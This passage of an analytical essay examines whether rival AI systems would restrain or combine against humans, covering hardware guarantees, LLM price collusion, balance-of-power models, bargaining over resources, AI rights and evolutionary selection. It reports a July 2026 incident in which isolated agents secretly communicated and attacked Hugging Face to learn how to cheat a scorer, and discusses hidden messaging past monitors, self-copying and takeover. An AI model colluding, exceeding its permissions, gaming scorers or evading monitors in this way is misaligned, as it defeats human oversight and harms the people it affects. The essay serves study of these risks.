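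Rivals could trust each other's promises more if AI chips enforced them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a guarantee processor to each advanced chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could prove what the chip had been used for or block uses prohibited by an agreement. A state could then accept limits today that would still apply after it became stronger.

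Each side would have to trust the processor, which the other might have designed with a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing it jointly, or fitting each chip with two processors made by opposing blocs and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would oversee the factories, track the chips and test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. Sampling is therefore better at catching a large secret training project than the theft of a powerful model, which might take only one compromised chip.

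The system would also have to cover older chips without guarantee processors, because a state could stockpile them for secret training. And it would control only what the chips do, so it could not stop a state from using a new weapon it had already developed with AI.

### Whether AI systems could make better promises

AI systems may be able to commit in ways that people can't, because others could inspect their code. Suppose two programs must decide whether to share next year's prize, and each can read the other's code before it acts. Each could contain the rule "share if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise refuse". Both would then share, and neither owner could gain by secretly rewriting their program, because the other program would detect the change and refuse. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

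Modern AI systems are much harder to read than such a program. An inspector can copy all of a neural network's numbers and still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. Saklakov points out that even checking whether a system would gain from a takeover could require an impractical amount of computation. An owner could also show inspectors one system and run another, or retrain the approved system later. Hardware guarantees could help prove which system is running, but not how it will behave.

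Simple contracts avoid some of these difficulties. A rising company's agent could place next year's payment in an account that releases it automatically, so the other side wouldn't have to predict the agent's behaviour. This works for money and perhaps for access to computing power, but only if the rising party can't seize the account or take the payment back. Mohseni warns that a far more capable AI might outthink whoever enforces its commitments. The terms would also reflect each side's bargaining power when they made the deal, so humans would do best to negotiate while AI systems still need them.

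In Fearon's model, if the declining side could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting a smaller share, the rising side would have to respect that threat, and the declining side could keep its share. But being better able to commit can also make conflict more likely. If two agents each irrevocably commit to fight unless they receive 60% of the same prize, they can no longer avoid a fight.

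## Whether AI systems would hold one another in check or combine

The models of commitment problems include only two parties. When there are three or more, each can seek allies, so its safety also depends on who would side with it. Some researchers hope that AI systems with different goals would restrain one another and so protect humans, who may become the weakest party. Others fear that the systems would ally against humans or divide up what humans own.

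### The case for mutual restraint

An AI system that tried to seize power would threaten its rivals as well as humans. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues that even rivals indifferent to humans may block an attempt to exterminate humanity if the attacker would gain more from it than they would. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that the success of a bid for power depends on the opposition it meets as well as on the system's own ability. Other AI systems could be part of that opposition.

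In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler makes the most detailed case that people can get trustworthy work from AI systems they don't trust if they arrange the systems so that collusion fails. Several systems would propose plans, others would look for faults, humans would choose a plan, and specialised agents would carry it out in small steps. A deceptive plan could then succeed only if every critic cooperated.

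Suppose each critic has a 5% chance of exposing such a plan. If the critics decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 23% with five critics, 64% with 20 and over 99% with 100. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance stays at 5% however many there are. Drexler therefore recommends critics with different histories and opposed goals. He also favors limited communication, one-off decisions and giving each system only the information its task requires. He notes that engineers already have practical reasons to do most of this, since varied critics also catch unintentional mistakes.

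Drexler's argument concerns question-answering systems inside a designed arrangement. In an economy, which nobody designs as a whole, firms choose their own agents, and these agents can deal with one another repeatedly and watch one another's prices. Drexler himself lists free communication and repeated, observable decisions among the conditions that make collusion easier.

### The case for combination

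The simplest argument that AI systems would combine is that each might gain more by uniting against humans than by betraying the others. If so, they would have a strong reason to find a way to unite. They could, for example, jointly build a successor whose objective gave some weight to each of theirs, then hand it all their resources. That would divide the gains and leave none of them able to cheat later. Humans could hardly join such a deal if they had no way to check what the successor would do. Systems far more capable than people might also find ways to unite that people hadn't thought of.

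A more modest argument, which does not assume superhuman ability, is that parties that negotiate with one another constantly can arrange a deal before an outsider has made an offer. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part.

Suppose humans own 30 units and two AI systems could seize them and take 15 each. Humans could offer the first system 16 for its protection and keep 14. The second system could then offer the first system 20 and take 10. Humans could reply by offering the second system 11 and keeping 19. Somebody can always improve on the last offer, so no alliance is secure, and the result may depend on who bargains fastest and whose promises the others believe. Humans are likely to bargain more slowly than the AI systems.

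A multipolar world also doesn't guarantee that humans have any power. Carlsmith compares humans in such a world to chimpanzees today, which have little power even though no single person or institution rules the world.

### Which coalitions can win

Balance-of-power theory studies how states with no government above them might keep one another in check. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assume that national leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. Before a state fights or joins an alliance, its leaders consider what later contests would follow. In the simplest version, a coalition with more than half of all resources wins and can take whatever the losers own.

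AI systems that could combine to eliminate a rival have a reason not to if they look ahead. If three systems hold 40, 35 and 25% of a region's computing power, the same shares as the three firms in the first section, any two can defeat the third. But if the two larger systems divided the smallest one's computing power between them, they would face each other alone, and the larger could then eliminate the smaller unless they were exactly equal. The one that expected to end up smaller would therefore want to keep the third system as a possible ally.

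The two larger systems could avoid this danger by agreeing to end with 50 each. But the threatened system can counter by giving 10 points to the system with 40, which then reaches 50 without a fight. The shares become 50, 35 and 15, and all three systems survive, which is called system stability.

These shares also have resource stability. The other two systems together can only match the system with 50, so they can't defeat it. The system with 50 can't attack without a partner, and if a partner let it gain anything, it would hold more than 50 and could then eliminate the partner too. In this model, a society of three or more parties has resource stability only when one of them holds exactly half the resources. This stability is fragile because the largest party would become a singleton if it grew slightly faster than the others.

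A party that isn't necessary to any winning coalition is in danger, because the others can take its resources without losing a useful ally. It can't save itself by offering to change sides, since its support never changes who wins. System stability therefore requires that every party be necessary to at least one winning coalition.

### Whether humans could tip the balance

Humans might survive among stronger AI systems by siding with whichever needed their help. Whether this works depends on how resources are divided among the AI systems. In each case below, humans hold 5% of resources and AI systems hold the rest.

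| Shares | Coalitions that win with no member to spare | Does any need the holder of 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 25, 5 | 40+30, 40+25, 30+25 | No |
| 45, 35, 15, 5 | 45+35, 45+15, 35+15+5 | Yes, one |
| 48, 47, 5 | 48+47, 48+5, 47+5 | Yes, two |

If three AI systems hold 40%, 30% and 25% of all resources and humans hold 5%, any two of the systems have a majority, so no winning coalition needs human support. Humans would need about 14% of all resources for that to change, assuming the three systems kept the same proportions among themselves.

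If three AI systems hold 45%, 35% and 15% and humans hold 5%, the systems with 35% and 15% have only 50% between them and need humans to form a majority. But if the system with 35% gained one percentage point from humans, those two systems would have 51% and could win alone, so humans would lose their importance while still holding 4%.

Helping a coalition win also doesn't make humans safe afterwards. Suppose the coalition of 35, 15 and 5 defeats the system with 45 and divides its resources. If each member takes 15, the shares become 50, 30 and 20, and nobody can eliminate anyone alone. If they instead divide the resources in proportion to their original shares, the largest member ends with about 64 and can eliminate both of its allies. Humans would have to insist on an equal split before the fight, but the commitment problem could make a promise to split equally worthless.

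An ally that cares about humans would be better protection. If the system with 25 in the first case were well aligned, it and humans would form a bloc of 30. Either of the other two systems would need that bloc to defeat the other. This supports the earlier argument for having many AI systems, since some may be aligned, but an aligned minority can protect humans only if winning coalitions need it.

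The model assumes that resources add up and the larger side always wins. Ordeshook and colleagues later added economic growth, preventive war, losses from war and geography. These could protect a small party if others would lose a lot by attacking it. Humans might also control something that every AI system needed, such as electricity, which would give them more leverage than would be expected from a 5% share. But the model treats each party as one decision-maker, and humans may be divided among rival states and firms.

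Another possible protection is collective security, in which every party promises to defend any other that is attacked. This could save even the holder of 5 in the first case, if the others kept their promises when they had nothing to gain from its survival. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook examine when collective security or a balance of power can protect every state without an outside authority to enforce agreements.

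### Two powers or several

Political scientists have long disagreed about how many great powers make the world most stable. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1964 that two are more stable than several, because each knows the other is its main threat and watches it closely, and neither depends much on allies. With several powers, a state can misjudge who will side with whom, or leave others to stop an aggressor.

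Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the opposite in the same year. Two powers form one pair, whereas five form ten, so states with more partners have more shared interests that cut across their quarrels. A state with four rivals can also give each of them only a quarter of its attention on average, which they expected to slow arms races.

The point about attention applies poorly to AI, because a system with enough computing power could run extra copies to watch every rival. Waltz's worry about misjudgement may apply better if AI systems change quickly and their alliances are hard to see. But his main example of two powers, the Cold War, is only one case.

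Both sides were mainly concerned with war between great powers, not with whether a weak party survives. For humans, how evenly matched the AI systems are may matter more than how many there are. If two systems held 48 and 47 percent of the power and humans held 5, humans could decide the contest by supporting either system, so their support would be more valuable than if they faced three systems with 40, 30 and 25 percent. The two systems in the first case could still divide the humans' share between them, but the weaker one would lose its only possible ally.

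### Rival sellers that keep prices high

Pricing algorithms provide some of the best evidence that rivals can combine, because sellers compete for the same customers. Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. As Baronchelli recounts, the algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They kept prices high by responding to price cuts with cuts of their own, which they gradually reversed over several rounds.

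The threat of retaliation can make high prices stable. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 per round when both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 once, then 6 in each of the next three rounds while the rival retaliates. Over the four rounds it earns 33, compared with 40 if it had kept its price high. A patient seller therefore keeps its price high, but a seller that considers only the current round undercuts its rival.

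Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed long training before they reached high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models reach them quickly without any special training. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-term profit, but didn't suggest colluding or retaliating and didn't reveal that its rival was a computer. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages. Prices still rose well above the competitive level, and with one set of instructions, profits came close to a monopolist's.

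Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also rewound some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which suggests that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. A 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

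Differences between sellers can weaken collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar experiments with agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
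| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A patient language model paired with a simple learning algorithm also failed to sustain collusion, and prices stayed between 2 and 8% above the competitive level. But a difference in model size had little effect on collusion, as the larger model led in setting the price and the smaller one followed. AI systems could therefore still combine in a society where some parties have stronger AI than others. Adding sellers didn't consistently lower prices either, since prices were higher with three agents than with two.

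Evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software raised margins in local duopolies, fits this pattern. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that margins rose only after both rivals had adopted the software. If the software had just been better at finding profitable prices, margins should have risen somewhat even when only one station used it.

AI systems can also combine by dividing a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models ran firms. Without communicating directly, the firms specialised in different products and so competed less. The paper also cites work on online shopping where platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' AI agents. The platforms and sellers had different roles, so systems don't have to be alike to profit at someone else's expense.

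Taking power from humans would be harder to coordinate than raising prices. Sellers can test one another with small price changes and punish a betrayal in the next round. Systems planning a takeover might have only one attempt, and a betrayal could end it.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together without permission during a test of their hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, carried out the investigation with the safety organisation Redwood Research.

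OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The group formed quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly.

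The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. METR found that they joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent coordinated much of the early work and gave out about a tenth of the assignments while it was active. The agents sometimes stopped coordinating and came into conflict, and they didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so some of their figures are estimates.

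The agents that cooperated in this incident had one developer, and most ran on the same internal model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that the only other model he names, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. The agents also had little reason to compete, because one agent's passing score did not disadvantage the others. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether systems built by rival companies, or working for hostile states, would combine.

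It is stronger evidence about isolation and numbers. Developers can't assume that agents will stay apart just because they are supposed to. Drexler lists large numbers as an obstacle to collusion, but this attack didn't need unanimous support, and about 500 agents stayed out without preventing it. Large numbers help more when a single refusal can stop the plan.

### Conditions that favour combination or prevent it

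AI systems with shared training can combine more easily because they can predict one another and tend to respond to the same argument in the same way. Using models from different developers should make combining harder, if the models reason differently. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that pairing a large model with a smaller one isn't enough.

Private channels help AI systems agree on a plan and assign roles. Researchers have shown that language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so people who read everything the models write may still miss an agreement. Blocking messages would make complicated plans harder to coordinate, but the pricing agents needed no messages because each could respond to the other's prices.

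Systems with different goals still have a reason to combine if they would both gain from it. Suppose one system wants computing power for biology and another wants it for finance. Both would benefit from seizing a human-owned data centre and taking half each. Opposed goals are better protection than merely different ones, because the systems' goals prevent such a deal only if one system's gain would be the other's loss, for example if either could use its half to overpower the other.

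A large enough reward for exposing a joint plan can break it up. Suppose five AI systems could take 100 units from humans and share them equally, with a 50% chance of success and nothing if they fail. Each system's expected share is 10, so one that cares only about its own payoff would do better to expose the plan for any reward above 10. With 20 systems, the expected share falls to 2.5, so any reward above 2.5 is enough. The same calculation applies to AI systems that humans employ as monitors, because the others could offer them a share.

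Such rewards work only if the systems believe that humans will still be able to deliver them and to protect the informer from retaliation. Humans would also need to check the evidence, because a system might falsely accuse a rival to collect a reward.

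## What could keep humans well off beside far more capable AI systems

Humans can reward an AI system for exposing a plot only while they control something it wants. They could lose that control if AI systems learned to do everything people do. Some economists, legal scholars and heads of AI companies still expect the relationship between humans and AI to stay good for humans. In November 2026, Mohseni tested this expectation with a model that also showed why humans might halt a transition to better AI. The aim was to find when humans would be at least as well off as they were before AI.

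### Dividing the resources

The model has two parties, humans and AI, who divide one unit of resources such as land, energy and computing power. Humans receive a share *x* and the AI keeps the rest. Human welfare is

1 − exp(−*sx*),

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 0.63. AI makes people more productive, so they can reach the same welfare with less. If *s* rises to 5, they need a share of only 0.2, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

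Three numbers describe the AI:

- Capability (κ) is how much of its own goal the AI could achieve with all the resources and full human help.
- Independence (θ) is the fraction of that output it could still produce with no human help.
- Alignment (α) is the weight it gives to human welfare instead of its own goal, from 0 to 1.

The model also includes each side's bargaining power and what each would lose in a conflict.

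A bargain guarantees humans only their disagreement point, which may be well below their position before AI. Suppose conflict would halve human welfare from its earlier level, to 0.32. With a productivity of 5, humans could reach 0.32 with 7.6% of the resources. If the AI had overwhelming bargaining power and 7.6% was enough to keep people working, it would offer them no more than that, even if it could produce nothing without them. Humans would then be half as well off as before, even though the agreement was peaceful.

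### What an indifferent AI would pay

An AI with an alignment of 0 gives humans resources only to keep them productive. If its capability is 10 and its independence is 0.7, it would produce 7 alone. Giving humans a quarter of the resources would raise its output to 7.5, so both sides would gain. But if its independence is 0.85, it would produce 8.5 alone, and giving humans even the fifth of the resources they need would reduce its output to 8.

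In general, an indifferent AI will give humans at most a share of 1 − θ, where θ is the AI's independence. Humans who need a share of 0.2 to match their earlier position can therefore get it only while θ is below 0.8. Raising the AI's capability from 10 to 100 doesn't change this limit, because its output grows tenfold with or without human help.

Humans may become worse off well before AI reaches its limits. Mohseni computed an example in which the AI gradually became more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. An agreement that benefited both sides remained possible for the first 63% of this progression, but from 27% onwards, the actual agreement left humans worse off than they were before AI.

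The ability to damage the AI is another source of leverage. If a conflict would cost the AI a fraction γ of its potential output, humans can match their earlier position only if

share humans need < (1 − θ) + γ.

Humans who need 0.2 would have to be able to destroy more than 20% of a fully independent AI's potential output. The ability to destroy 3 units would be enough if the AI's capability were 10, where 3 units is 30% of output, but not if it were 100, where it is 3%. The AI would also be better off without humans, so it would have a reason to remove the threat.

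Competition among AI systems for human help doesn't raise the limit on what humans can receive. If the systems' independence is 0.9, rivals will bid up to 10% of the resources for human cooperation, and the winner gains nothing by offering more. Competition among humans reduces how much the systems need to offer, so the benefit goes mainly to whoever controls a chokepoint.

Mohseni points to similar cases in nature and farming. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell steeply once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. These cases show that a useful partner can become dispensable, but they don't show that humans will become dispensable to AI systems.

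### Whether humans would stay useful

The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that AI would end the need for human work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), he relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose a unit of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there would sacrifice $2,000 of engineering, so it makes more sense to let the human see the patient.

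This works because computing power is scarce and human work doesn't use it. Cheaper computing wouldn't necessarily end the scarcity, since a richer society would find more valuable uses for it. Smith also cites Rock's law, under which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

Smith's argument contradicts Mohseni's assumption that AI becomes fully independent. But comparative advantage alone doesn't ensure that humans stay well off. Suppose human work raises AI output from 95 to 100. Trade still benefits both sides, but an indifferent AI would give up at most 5% of the resources for that help, far less than the 20% humans need in the earlier example. As *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, comparative advantage is compatible with collapsing wages and fewer jobs.

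Smith recognises another exception. AI and people both need energy and land, and AI might become valuable enough to bid up the prices of these beyond what people could afford. If the food, fuel and housing that supported an hour of the doctor's work cost more than $200, the doctor couldn't live on that work. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine in a similar way, and the famine killed millions.

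Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, adding that it could be read as a case for limiting data centres' use of land and energy. He also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, whereas Mohseni's AI keeps whatever it doesn't give away. Smith is not confident that humans will stay in charge, and in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) he writes that humanity's destiny is mostly out of its hands.

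### Contracts and property for AI

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this pushes humans and AI towards conflict. A company gains by shutting down or retraining a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system gains by resisting. Their model gives each side a choice between attacking the other and leaving it alone. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. Each cell gives the human payoff first:

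| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked. A contract not to attack wouldn't solve this, because there might be no court or opponent left to enforce it after a successful attack.

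Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for harm. Corporations already have these rights. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and both sides could trust a court to enforce the deal. In one of their examples, a buyer pays 3 for goods worth 6 to the buyer and 1 to the seller. Without an enforceable contract, the sale doesn't happen because neither side trusts the other.

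Each trade is small, but the gains add up. Suppose trade adds 150 a year to each side's payoff, and each side values next year's gains at 95% of this year's. All the gains together are then worth 3,000 today, which raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000. A surprise attack is worth only 5,000, so neither side gains by breaking the peace. If trade added less than 100 a year, attacking would again be the better choice. Trade makes peace possible in this example but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expected to be attacked would still do better to attack, getting 1,000 instead of nothing.

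Salib and Goldstein argue that a simple right not to be shut down would be less effective than allowing AI systems to trade with humans. Such a right makes the AI better off only by making humans worse off, and humans would struggle to make a credible promise to respect it. Trade creates new value for both. It also gives AI systems wealth to lose, so fines could deter them from fraud or violence. AI systems might use their earnings to gain power, but Salib and Goldstein expect the benefits to outweigh this risk.

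The proposal covers AI systems of roughly human ability, with wide margins in both directions. Humans can already switch off weaker systems, and much stronger ones may need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. Salib and Goldstein therefore accept that their argument doesn't cover the case that worries Mohseni most. But they disagree with Mohseni about how soon AI would stop needing people, because they think comparative advantage could keep humans useful long after AI surpasses them. If they are wrong, the yearly gains from trade would shrink towards zero, removing the reason for peace.

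Their model also treats all AI systems as one player. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests legal rights would matter among the systems too. It proposes that each system own its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computing resources it needs to exist. It would benefit from protection against rival AI systems as well as humans, so it would have a reason to support the law even if it no longer traded with people.

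### Laws that outlast human usefulness

The economist Robin Hanson similarly argued in 2009 that humans should care less about whether AI shares their values than about whether everyone accepts the same law. People could then live on income from what they owned, much as retired people do. This view contradicts Mohseni's assumption that what each side receives depends on its disagreement point. Under a secure law, humans who owned a fifth of the resources would keep that fifth even if no AI needed their help.

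AI systems might uphold a law protecting human property because a system that took human property would make its rivals worry about their own. However, they could protect one another's property and exclude humans, as the European powers did with African rulers at the Berlin Conference. Humans might be more likely to be included if the systems could not easily separate human property from their own. If human pension funds owned shares in thousands of AI-run firms, for example, seizing those shares could disrupt the systems' own investments.

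Somebody must also enforce the law. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that under any acceptable scheme of AI rights, humans would keep the right to have their states protect them from harm by AI. But a state can honour that right only if it is strong enough to restrain the AI. Mohseni argues that once humans lose their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself. The other AI would have to care about humans, and a built-in constraint is a form of alignment.

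### How much an AI would have to care

When an AI is fully independent and humans can't threaten it, only its alignment can keep them at their earlier level of welfare. The required alignment is at least

κ*x*ₕ/(κ*x*ₕ + 0.63),

where *x*ₕ is the share humans need. With a share of 0.2 and a capability of 10, leaving humans that share costs the AI 2 units of output and gives humans 0.63 units of welfare. The AI considers this worthwhile only if its alignment is at least 0.76. At a capability of 100, the same share costs 20 units, and the minimum rises to 0.97.

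This minimum applies to any method of bargaining. If the AI can dictate the terms, humans get only what it would choose to give them, so it must care somewhat more:

| Capability | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI dictates terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

These figures depend on the units the model uses for human welfare and the AI's goal, so 0.97 isn't a target a developer could test for. The important result is that the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows.

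Caring about the wrong measure makes the problem harder. Suppose an AI has an alignment of 0.97, but half the weight it gives to humans goes to something its actions can't affect. In the model, it would behave like an AI with an alignment of 0.94, which is too low at a capability of 100.

The rise towards 1 depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to its value to humans. This would be true of an AI whose goal was to do as much computing as possible, but perhaps not of one whose goal was to run a particular factory well.

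According to Mohseni, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that satisfying people would take few resources, so an AI with limited wants would have little reason to harm them. An AI that no longer needed humans might leave them alone. Growth could also help if it benefited humans as much as AI. When capability rises from 10 to 100 and human productivity rises from 5 to 50, humans need a share of only 0.02, and the minimum alignment stays at 0.76.

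This disagreement makes a large difference in Mohseni's computations. In cases where AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could make conflict very damaging for humans, the median required alignment was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, but only 0.51 if that value stayed fixed. Barnett's objection greatly weakens the claim that alignment must be almost perfect, but some alignment is still necessary in most of these cases.

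People may also want to be able to correct the AI, which can't be satisfied with food and money alone. If an AI has limited wants, an upper limit on the alignment it needs to accept correction is

ρ/(ρ + *c*),

where ρ is the chance that humans with full control would correct the AI, and *c* is the importance they give to control compared with consumption. If *c* is 0.5, the limit is 0.17 when ρ is 0.1 and 0.64 when ρ is 0.9. Better oversight interferes more with the AI's own plans, so the AI has to care more about humans to accept it.

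Mohseni obtained similar results for highly independent AI with three different rules for dividing the gains from a bargain. But these are variations on one model that nobody has replicated, and nobody has measured the independence or alignment of real AI systems on the model's scales. The claims that AI will become independent of humans and that its goals will be insatiable are assumptions that the mathematics doesn't prove.

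### Which AI systems spread

As developers and users copy some AI systems and retire others, the selection effect described in the first section could favour those that keep more for themselves, even if most began well aligned.

Suppose aligned systems leave humans a fifth of the resources and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned system with probability *q* and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned systems spread if

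σ*q* < share that aligned systems leave to humans.

With a penalty of 0.8 and a detection rate of 0.5, a misaligned system loses 0.4 on average. That is more than the 0.2 it gains by giving humans nothing, so misaligned systems die out.

The result can change if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems. In Mohseni's model, detection then falls as misalignment spreads, and the population has a tipping point at

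1 − 0.2/(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5.

If 40% of the systems are misaligned, the expected penalty is 0.24, so their number falls. If 60% are misaligned, the penalty is only 0.16, and they take over. If systems learned to hide their misalignment and the initial detection rate fell to 0.3, the tipping point would drop to 17%.

Aligned systems that give resources to humans grow more slowly than systems that keep everything, so an aligned minority might not be able to protect humans for long. Imagine that aligned and indifferent systems each hold half of all AI resources and earn 10% a year on them. The aligned systems give 40% of their earnings to humans and reinvest the rest, while the indifferent systems reinvest everything. Humans receive 20% of all earnings at first, but the aligned systems' resources grow by only 6% a year while the others' grow by 10%. After 40 years, the aligned systems hold less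 than 19% of the total, so they couldn't provide the original 20% even by giving away everything they earned. To protect humans for long, they would also have to restrain the indifferent systems.

In one of Mohseni's simulations, 80% of the systems started with an alignment of at least 0.99. Average human welfare stayed above its earlier level for 75% of the way from dependent to independent AI when there was no selection, but for only 29% of the way when selection was fast.

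Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition already exposes AI to natural selection. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, he expects this to give AI systems drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources, even if no developer wants those traits. For example, a company might retire a system that often asked permission and keep one that acquired more computing power and finished its work faster. If many companies made such choices, they would favour systems that are harder to restrain.

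Competition could also harm humans without any single system directing it. In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that automate their management one task at a time and increasingly trade with one another. A company that slowed down to protect people would lose business to its rivals. Together the companies eventually use up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Shutting one down wouldn't help much, because others would take over its work.

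### Breeding or natural selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that competition between companies need not favour selfish systems. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people decide which animals or plants reproduce. Developers, customers and regulators mostly want AI to be helpful and obedient, so selection could make it less selfish over time. Mohseni's model can include this selection by counting a developer's decision to retire a system as a penalty. In the example above, developers who deleted every misaligned system they found would need to find only just over one in five to stop such systems spreading.

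Domestication works only if breeders can recognise the traits they want. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people must judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails disastrously in an average of one in 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of doing so in a 1,000-task test, but would fail about 100 times in a million tasks of ordinary use.

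AI may also be harder to domesticate than animals. Farmers can breed sheep for better wool without making them harder to control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help them escape control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves in a game, while an agent may be able to run software, spend money and copy files.

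Having many people breed AI systems could help or hurt. Boudry notes that thousands of people bred dogs and crops for different purposes, which made them more varied rather than uniformly dangerous. But some people will breed AI for fraud or cyberattacks, and anyone can modify an open-weight model. Boudry accepts this danger but attributes it to the people who choose those traits rather than to blind evolution. The harm to victims is much the same either way, but the distinction matters when deciding whom to regulate.

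Both sides agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could become dangerous. In a simulation called Tierra, simple programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved without anyone designing them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its account of Müller and colleagues' work, points out that AI systems could evolve much faster than living things because they could pass on what they had learned and deliberately improve their copies.

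The two sides disagree about how close this danger is. Boudry says humans still decide which AI systems survive, even in experiments where coding agents rewrite themselves, because people set the tests the agents must pass. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that these abilities didn't come from evolution, but think such abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators measure when a system has become able to evolve, because the line between breeding and an ecosystem is otherwise hard to enforce.

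Self-copying AI could be difficult to get rid of, because imperfect attempts to delete it would favour the copies that were best at hiding, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks it plausible that some systems will eventually escape and reproduce, but he expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and security software. He would rely on well-aligned AI systems to hunt down the others. In Mohseni's model, that defence fails if the hunters come from the same population and misalignment has already passed the tipping point.

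## Which human groups would hold power

The limits in the last section apply to humanity as a whole, but some people could keep their leverage much longer than others. For example, AI systems might still need a chip factory long after they stopped needing accountants. The factory's owner could bargain with them, while the accountants would depend on the goodwill of the owner, the state or the AI.

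### Why leverage needs a chokepoint

Suppose an AI system needs a batch of chips that is worth 45 to it, and only one firm makes them. The firm earned 10 before AI arrived, but would earn only 5 now if it didn't sell to the AI, so 5 is its disagreement point. A sale creates a gain of 40. If the two sides split that equally, the firm ends with 25 and the AI with 20.

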